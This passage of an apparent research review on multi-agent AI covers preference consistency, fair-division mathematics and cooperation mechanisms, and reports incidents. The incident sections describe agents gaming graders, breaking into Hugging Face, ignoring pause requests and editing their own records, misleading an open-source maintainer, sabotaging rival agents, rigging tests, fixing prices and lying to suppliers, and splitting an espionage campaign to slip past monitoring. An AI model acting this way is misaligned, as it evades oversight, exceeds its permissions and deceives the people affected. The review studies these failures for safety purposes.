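Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The standard is harsh because one small dip counts as a failure, yet a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what makes the models more coherent than of how coherent they are.

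Preferences also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order in which a model ranked outcomes was broadly the same across tasks, but the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift that large, a model that counts one life in some region as worth two elsewhere might count it as worth only 0.8 in a different task. This matters for merging because a weighted sum depends on these rates as well as on the order. More capable models may not be more consistent. When the models ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings differed significantly between tasks in 33 of 60 comparisons, against 15 of 60 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

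A model might also rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Other language models, which didn't know what was at stake, judged the work and preferred the version written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better version 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognise extra effort.

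The best evidence on the other side is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models had to choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A). Models tended to pick the shorter version of dull jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, and avoided questions where the honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences affected what the models did, at least when they had a choice of work.

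Present models thus seem to have a fairly stable ranking of familiar options, which influences what they pick. But they don't seem to trade options off at fixed rates, and they show little sign of a drive to bring about what they rank highly. The kind of merger Dai first described requires more than this, so the critic is right about mergers between today's models.

A jointly built successor is less remote. Mazeika and colleagues' experiment resembles a crude version of one. They used language models to simulate citizens with profiles from US census data, recorded how often these citizens preferred each outcome, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer in the same proportions. The model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, which shows that developers can put a group's preferences into one model without writing down a utility function. But nobody bargained over the result,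 and on open questions the retrained model named its own top-ranked outcome only 30% of the time. Parties to a real merger would also need to check the successor's values. If they can't read those values directly, they have to rely on tests, and Trhlik and colleagues' findings suggest that a test in one setting gives limited assurance about others.

Much of the theory doesn't require AIs to have utility functions. Critch and Russell combine the objectives of the *principals*, regardless of how the shared agent works inside. People can't write these objectives down, so developers would probably ask a language model to infer them from what people say they want. Several research systems already do this.

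*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests that step with offers of an item at a price, and assumes that an offer is worth the item's value to the person minus the price. Suppose a model judges that someone would rather buy a toaster for $30 than a kettle for $20. The toaster must then be worth at least $10 more to that person than the kettle, so they should also prefer a $50 toaster to a $45 kettle. If the model judges otherwise, no set of values can explain both judgments. As the title reports, the models' judgments were inconsistent. A merged agent that relied on them would start from the wrong objectives, but researchers can study and improve this step now, with ordinary people and existing models.

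### What mathematics can settle without a system to test

The second complaint is that theorists have no practical results to correct their mistakes. An engineer who designs a bridge badly will eventually see it fail, but nobody has run a merged agent for two governments or extrapolated humanity's wishes.

Researchers have still caught serious errors by argument alone. Cederborg found a flaw in one version of coherent extrapolated volition, and Agrawal and colleagues proved that deference to a human can fail in groups.

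Research on dividing goods fairly shows how far this can go and where it stops. *The Mathematics of Impossible Fairness* (University of Illinois, 2026) recounts the history of EFX ("envy-free up to any item"), a standard for sharing items that cannot be cut up, such as paintings. A division is EFX if removing any one item from a person's share would leave nobody else envying that share. If Alice and Bob divide three equally good paintings, giving two to Alice and one to Bob is EFX, because Bob would not envy Alice if either of her paintings were removed.

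When researchers introduced the EFX standard in 2016, they did not know whether such a division always exists. Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2018 that it does for two people, and Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg and Kurt Mehlhorn proved it in 2020 for three people with additive values, meaning that each person values a set of items at the sum of the items' individual values. More recently, another group used a computer solver to find a case in which three people with more complicated preferences have no EFX division. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, showed that for any number of people from four upwards, some list of chores has no EFX division, even when the burdens of the chores simply add up. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* still listed the version with goods and additive values as unsolved.

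Researchers got these results without building a system, and designers can use them to avoid promising what no system can deliver. But mathematics can't settle whether people should be satisfied with an EFX division. If Alice and Bob have to divide a house and a spoon, giving Alice the house and Bob the spoon is EFX, because removing Alice's only item leaves nothing for Bob to envy.

The open questions about new coordination mechanisms can be sorted in the same way.

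| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Can a merging rule reward honest reports of beliefs and still be Pareto-optimal? | A proof or a counterexample |
| Is there always a starting weight that leaves both principals no worse off than without a deal? | A proof or a counterexample, once someone defines what happens without a deal |
| Will a principal who is losing influence keep to the bargain? | Experiments with people, and with AI agents acting for them |
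| Can a model predict what someone will think after reflection? | Records of people's views before and after they study an issue |
| Should a shared agent honour a bet that rests on a mistaken belief? | A value judgment |
| Who should count in collective idealisation, and how much? | A value judgment |

The complaint that this work is too early is strongest for the questions that need data. Even for these, researchers can learn a good deal before anyone builds a merged agent, because they can recruit people for experiments and already run experiments on contracts between AI agents. Results from small groups or weak agents may not carry over to governments or far more capable systems, and no proof can show that they will. A working system would help people see more clearly what they are choosing when they make the value judgments, but they would still have to make those judgments themselves.

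### Leaving the work to AI

In 2021, Quinn collected opinions about multi/multi delegation. One was that researchers should solve the single/single case and ask the resulting superintelligence to solve the rest. If that is a good plan, early work on new mechanisms is mostly wasted.

Christiano agreed that AI systems would presumably do most of the work of improving how people and AIs coordinate. But he argued that people could get the benefits much earlier by doing some of it themselves. Getting them earlier may be critical if AI causes a lot of chaos before it becomes much better than people at designing new ways to cooperate. He compared this to alignment, where people could also wait for AI to do the research but might then be too late.

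Quinn also worried that people might ask an AI for a solution to a multi/multi problem and get back something they couldn't understand. If they had studied the subject, they would be better able to judge the proposal. Quinn thought this probably applied only to existing mechanisms, such as contracts and votes.

Recent AI results in mathematics bear on both arguments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems, solved roughly 10% of them, and used about three hours of heavy computation for each one it solved. Whole research communities had spent years on these problems. Hardly anyone has worked on merged utility functions, and Critch and Russell needed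 only basic mathematics for their theorem, so many of the remaining problems in that area are probably easier than those on OpenAI's list.

This supports part of the critic's case, because a researcher who plans to spend a year proving a theorem about merging should first give the problem to an AI. It also weakens the claim that the field is intractable, since anyone who can state a problem precisely may now get an answer within days.

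Stating the problem is the harder part. Aaronson, who began teaching a university course on alignment theory that autumn, notes that the subject has no textbook and no agreed core of theorems, so the course runs as a discussion seminar. Critch's request for a satisfactory theory of negotiation has the same difficulty, because a model cannot prove that a theory is satisfactory until someone decides what it has to satisfy. An AI could propose definitions too, but people would have to judge them, which is what worried Quinn.

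The Unique Games proof gives some idea of how hard that might be. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and still found OpenAI's paper unreadable without an AI's help. After about three weeks of study with other specialists and the model GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz could explain it in public talks. The proof's central construction was entirely new, but the specialists' years in the field evidently helped them understand it. So prior study may also be useful for new mechanisms, contrary to what Quinn expected.

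Moshkovitz also had the advantage that a proof checker had already confirmed the theorem, so mathematicians could rely on it before they understood it. A government considering a merged agent would lack that advantage, because no program can certify that people ought to accept a definition of fairness. Even in mathematics, results without a formal check are less secure, and a claimed advance on the Hodge conjecture in the same release turned out to contain a sign error.

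How well can AI judge such questions itself? Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measure how models reason where experiments and proofs give little guidance. Their index combines three tests:

- **Judging arguments (60% of the score).** Models rate 1,461 objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The score depends on how closely their ratings match those of experts.
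- **Consistency (20%).** Models state probabilities and preferences that should fit together. For example, they should not consider "A and B" more likely than A alone.
- **Decision theory (20%).** Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, about situations such as dealing with a copy of oneself or with someone who can predict one's choices.

Experts disagree, so even an ideal model would score about 85 out of 100 on judging arguments. This puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the decision-theory questions right, but the best scores on the other two tests were well below their ceilings.

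As in mathematics, models do best where an answer is plainly right or wrong. The consistency results also matter for merging, because contradictory probabilities would make the weights in Critch and Russell's rule arbitrary. The index is less informative about fairness. It has no separate test of bargaining or ethics, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Cooper. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Such judgments take far more human time per item than checking a formal proof.

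Oesterheld wants to improve models' reasoning about these subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes a talk in which he called for better datasets and benchmarks on fair bargaining, ethics and equilibrium selection. Equilibrium selection is the problem of getting agents to settle on a good equilibrium when there are several, as in the undersea-cable example. One group of participants proposed studying how well language models can extrapolate people's preferences when acting or voting on their behalf, which would begin to test collective idealisation. People have to do work like this beforehand to prepare AI to take over the research.

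The benchmark scores also give a rough idea of how much time is left. They have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores on the argument-judging test to start nearing their ceiling around August 2027. If so, a project that takes five years to produce anything useful will probably finish after AI could have done it better. But the period Christiano had in mind could last longer than the scores suggest, because a model that rates arguments as experts do may still be unable to design an arrangement that rival governments would sign.

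Some mistakes during that period may be impossible to undo. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies catastrophic failures of cooperation between AIs, considers what happens if AIs can make binding commitments. Two AIs might each create a successor that must demand 60% of a disputed resource. If each does so before learning what the other did, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down. A better bargaining method developed a month later would not help them. This strengthens Christiano's case for research that could prevent such commitments, but gives less reason to hurry over a complete design for collective idealisation, because people could still adopt one later.

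## Multi-agent failures seen in present AI systems

Researchers can already study failures among AI agents in deployed systems. By 2026 companies were running thousands of agents. Some of those agents did damage together, and the organisations that ran them published detailed accounts. Near-term multi-agent safety deserves priority only if such damage comes at least partly from the interaction between agents. If it comes from faults that each agent has alone, ordinary work on single agents would be the better remedy.

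### Three types of failure and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Two delivery robots, for example, might both move to the same side of a hospital corridor and block each other. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two companies' schedulers both grab capacity on a shared computing cluster. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high.

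The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. These factors also affect people and companies, but can take different forms among AI agents, which developers can copy as often as they like.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent knows something that others don't, and may hide or misstate it |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group |
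| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful habits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in a feedback loop that nobody can predict |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't take back a threat |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents attack together, or one compromised agent endangers the rest |

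In 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, and much of their report was therefore a forecast. A large real case occurred in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second reports what two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in six days at OpenAI. They took no payment for this work.

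OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Nearly all of those later involved ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to make a failed task look like a success. That search led them to Hugging Face, where about 700 of them joined the attack, running code on dozens of the company's servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

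The agents wrongly believed that a grader would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and they put great effort into fooling it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The group worked like a loose organisation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test so the others could learn from the result. The investigators judge that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved several of the group's results, even if it had run for a very long time. The agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

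The agents also influenced one another's judgment. One stopped because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised. When another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission and continued. While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Anderson, whose article for the Cooperative AI Foundation drew on an earlier OpenAI conference talk, knew of no agent that had tried to stop the group. But according to OpenAI's fuller account, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

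The attack and the scale of the messaging are well established. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents' reasons are less certain. The investigators had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered part of the record of their own actions, but every case the investigators found was a small test.

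The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, since many were already confident their tasks were impossible.

OpenAI's explanation of why the agents began to communicate is also an interpretation. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to others, and it believes this habit carried over to settings where it had not allowed communication. Its monitors did find that unauthorised messages became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and the first known message was sent during training, on 12 May. But the outside investigators did not examine training, so nobody independent has checked the explanation.

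Anderson goes further and expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with a large aim has more reason to recruit help. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence from this case is mixed. The group gained access to a great many systems but mostly stuck to the modest goal of passing a test.

### A government test and an espionage campaign

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found a smaller case a few weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The testers had allowed internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to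 trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used these. This is clear evidence of coordination between runs that the testers had treated as separate. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the case is better evidence of how far a single agent will go than of how groups behave. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and whether it believed parts of the situation were fictional.

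In the third case, people directed the agents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber-espionage. Anderson recounts that the group split the campaign into parts that looked harmless and gave them to several Claude sub-agents. Anderson counts this as a multi-agent failure because Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from its separate parts. That is a reasonable reading, but the agents did roughly what the hackers asked, and a single agent given the same parts in separate conversations might also have complied. The case mainly shows that monitoring has to follow a task across all the agents working on it.

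### When helping costs nothing

Experiments are better than incidents at separating the causes of a failure. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which agents have no reason to withhold help. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. An agent can see who holds what, ask for anything it lacks, and send copies of what it has, all for free. It earns money only from its own completed tasks, but the researchers tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

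The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as you can. Simple programs that follow it complete about 204 tasks. The researchers tested eight language models against this standard, then automated one half of the exchange at a time. If software makes all the requests, a poor result suggests that agents aren't sending what others need. If software answers all the requests, a poor result means that agents are failing to ask for information or submit finished work. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best possible score.

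| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

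The most striking case is OpenAI's o3, which plays almost perfectly when software answers the requests, so it evidently understands the game, but does very badly when other agents depend on it. Agents also wrote private notes before each move, and 39.3% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although bargaining could only slow the group down.

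The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. In the ordinary game it answered 94.6% of the requests it received, which doesn't look like withholding. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% only when software made the requests. The flood of automatic messages may have changed how it played. If so, the test doesn't isolate unwillingness to help as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues suggest.

Simple remedies worked well for some models. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task pays, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best strategy roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, possibly because Sonnet had been using that information to coordinate.

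The study found no significant link between a model's general ability and its score. But it tested only eight models, so it could easily have missed a real link, and newer models may behave differently. The study does show that a model can understand a shared goal and how to reach it, and still fail to help.

### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had incompatible goals. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

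Agents from every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own code. In some runs, they later realized they had just received different instructions, so they cleaned up the damage, called a truce and asked a human to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

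This suggests that the problem is shrinking, but not simply because the models have become more capable. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals first and made peace afterwards, and Anthropic warns that capable agents can use force more quickly. A truce may also serve the agents' users poorly. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing programming language, and the losers gave up the work their users had assigned. The agent working in Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. This resembles the problem of false reports in merging.

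Anthropic based the experiment's design on behaviour it had seen in actual use, but it created the conflict deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often real agents receive contradictory orders.

### Cartels and broken promises

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list of offers and matched each other's prices to the penny.

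Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. The agents each manage their own vending machine at the same location, which leads to price wars. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 went to extreme lengths to beat its competitors and formed a price-fixing cartel.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that earlier Claude models had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and had stopped the other behaviours. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that some of the old behaviour came back in Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and lied to a supplier about having a better offer. When it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start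 a price-fixing deal. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents.

Anthropic traced the bad behaviour to training for business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, so this is only partly true. Even so, Anthropic removed much of the deception by changing how it trained one model, without any new rules for the market. Price-fixing seems harder to remove this way, since agents that only pursue profit can keep prices high without lying or even communicating.

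These are simulations, so no customer lost money. The agents may also have treated the exercise as a game, in which ruthless play is more acceptable.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe group

A group of agents can lack a safety property that each of its members has. The espionage campaign shows one way this happens. An agent that refuses harmful requests can judge only the requests it receives, so if someone divides a harmful project into small enough parts, no agent receives one it would refuse.

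Running many agents can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around some restriction. A developer who tests the agent a few dozen times will probably conclude that the restriction holds. But among 1,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents can also send messages, the one that succeeds can tell all the others, and the restriction then fails for everyone. The attack on Hugging Face grew in much this way, with hundreds of agents joining after one posted a method that worked.

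Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten people each have a 10% chance of misjudging a situation, and their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong in only one case out of ten billion. Ten copies with the same error rate that always err together will all be wrong in one case out of ten. Real agents fall between these extremes, but their choices can be very similar. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name.

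Such uniformity can make a shared system break down because of behavior that would cause little trouble in a single agent. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity. The agents all decided to check the queue very often, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Uniformity is also a problem for oversight. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, both may miss the same thing or fall for the same argument, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models. Agrawal and colleagues proved that deference to humans can also fail in a group.

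Developers rarely test for these failures. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, in the system cards that developers publish with new models.

### How much of the harm comes from interaction

The clearest way to separate the effects of interaction from the faults of single agents is to run the same model alone and in a group. Anthropic did this with decisions such as whom to hire. It gave four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice, and gave each decisive fact to only one of them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of other models in only 17% to 36%. Each model took part in 400 discussions, so this is strong evidence that the interaction caused the errors.

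A comparison of hacking ability gave a less clear result. Anthropic had 45 cooperating agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and had independent agents search assigned parts of the same projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In code that both had searched, the cost per flaw was similar. Anderson argues that cooperation helps more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond.

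Nobody has published such a comparison for the attack on Hugging Face. Agents usually discovered the message board while already looking for ways to cheat, a fault each agent had individually. OpenAI had also left out many of its usual protections. It later found that running the same test with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

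Much of the remedy is therefore ordinary single-agent safety work, such as teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible. But this would not address the agent that overcame its doubts because another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. Most likely, faults in single agents started the attack and interaction between agents made it much larger, though nobody can yet say by how much.

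It is also hard to say how often such failures happen. About 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents used the message board, and AISI found unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs. Both figures come from very hard tests with some safeguards off, so neither gives a rate for everyday use. Standard tests can't give one either. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 safety tests for agents and ran twelve models on four of them, none of which was chosen to measure multi-agent risks. Agreement between the four tests' rankings of the models was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

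The known harm includes an espionage campaign and a break-in at a company, but falls far short of a catastrophe. Most of it comes from agents under one organisation's control, which Critch and Krueger would call single/multi delegation. Failures between agents that serve different organisations, the multi/multi case, have so far appeared mainly in simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues expect these failures to be harder to control because no single organisation can reach all the agents involved. OpenAI could stop its test runs when it finally understood what its agents were doing, but nobody would have had the power to do that if the same agents had belonged to a thousand different companies.

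## Cooperation mechanisms that can be tested on present AI agents

Even when agents belong to many companies, the operator of the marketplace or network where they meet can change the rules for how they interact, for example by enforcing contracts or showing agents each other's records. Researchers can test such changes on present models, so this work falls between the theory of merged agents and the investigation of incidents.

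A contract or a reputation system changes an agent's payoffs, information or available actions so that cooperating becomes its best option. The agents remain separate and as selfish as before, unlike in a merger. The designer doesn't need to know their true objectives, although the agents may still have to agree on terms.

### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the first comparison of several such mechanisms on the same AI agents. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning) played four social dilemmas against one another and made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

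One of the four games is the prisoner's dilemma. The two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player who meets a stranger once will defect, and each mechanism changes this in a different way.

Under *repetition*, the same two players meet again with an 80% chance after each round, so they play five rounds on average. If each cooperates for as long as the other does, each earns 10 points on average. Against a player using this strategy, one that always defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7.

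Under *reputation*, players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's recent games. A second version also shows them the records of the partner's earlier opponents, which in principle helps them tell an unprovoked defection from a deserved punishment.

*Mediation* lets a player hand its decision to a third party that follows a public rule. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. With such a mediator, delegating is never worse than deciding for oneself. A *contract* makes players pay one another based on their actions. If a defector owes a cooperating partner 2 points, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting, whatever the other player does. For both mechanisms, each agent proposed a mediator or contract and the group voted on the proposals.

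Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four families can sustain cooperation. If a game has an equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers, each mechanism creates a new equilibrium with the better payoffs. In the proof, the players keep to the better outcome until one deviates, and then all return to the original equilibrium, so no selfish player gains by deviating. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds.

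The next table gives the average results over the four games. A score of 0 means everyone defects, and 1 means everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | not available |
| Reputation (earlier opponents' records too) | 0.227 | not available |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
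| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn the most. All six models started with equal shares, and the better earners gained share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperate with one another.

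This is encouraging, because people often fear that competition will weed out cooperative agents. But the simulation could select only among six general-purpose models. A company might train an agent specifically to exploit a mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues left testing against such agents for later work.

### Why similar guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but agents may not find it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so agents that expect each other to defect have no reason to change. The guarantee is also weaker for the simpler reputation system, and for repetition and reputation when players see only the last three rounds, as they did in the main experiments.

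Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what has changed and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs outright, but with reputation an agent has to interpret a partner's history and guess how future partners will interpret its own.

The details fit this explanation. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other mechanism. The version that gave them more information did worse. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Voting may have helped too, since one well-designed contract was often enough to make a whole group cooperate, even if some members had proposed bad ones.

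Agents can score well on average even when the gains are split unevenly. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice", which would have been bad for anyone who relied on it as a negotiator.

Tewolde stresses that the scores apply to particular implementations, not to whole families of mechanisms. A reputation system in which agents first agree on what counts as good behaviour might do much better. The games are also far simpler than a real market, and they applied the payments in every accepted contract automatically, whereas real agents can break their agreements.

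### Contracts that agents write and keep

Agents do worse when they have to write a contract in ordinary language and then decide whether to honour it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that current models negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that makes concessions by a fixed rule. They left out contingencies that ordinary language would have let them cover, and they broke contracts when it suited them. Instructing the agents not to break contracts reduced the problem, as did incentives based on repeated dealings, but often at a substantial loss to the parties. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents bargain poorly in asymmetric settings, and most real negotiations are asymmetric.

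The score of 0.801 therefore shows what contracts can do when something outside the agents guarantees payment. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, can provide this guarantee. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes a project in which AI agents negotiated agreements and turned them into smart contracts. The agents can complete in seconds a negotiation that may take people months or years. Marro says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement. That may be true of the payment, but a program cannot detect whether the goods arrived broken, so disputes about physical events would still need an arbitrator.

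ARIA, a British government research agency, funded Marro's work and has set up a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let agents deal with each other securely. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), makes much the same argument about cheap labour as Christiano did. Nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution, so a street is either closed to vehicles or open to all of them. If agents negotiated, a delivery van could pay residents a small fee to drive through.

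Other examples in the thesis involve things that people cannot do at all. A bank cannot prove that its staff have forgotten a customer's financial history, but an AI agent might be able to prove that it has deleted the data. This would be an entirely new coordination mechanism, and it is far closer to use than a merged utility function.

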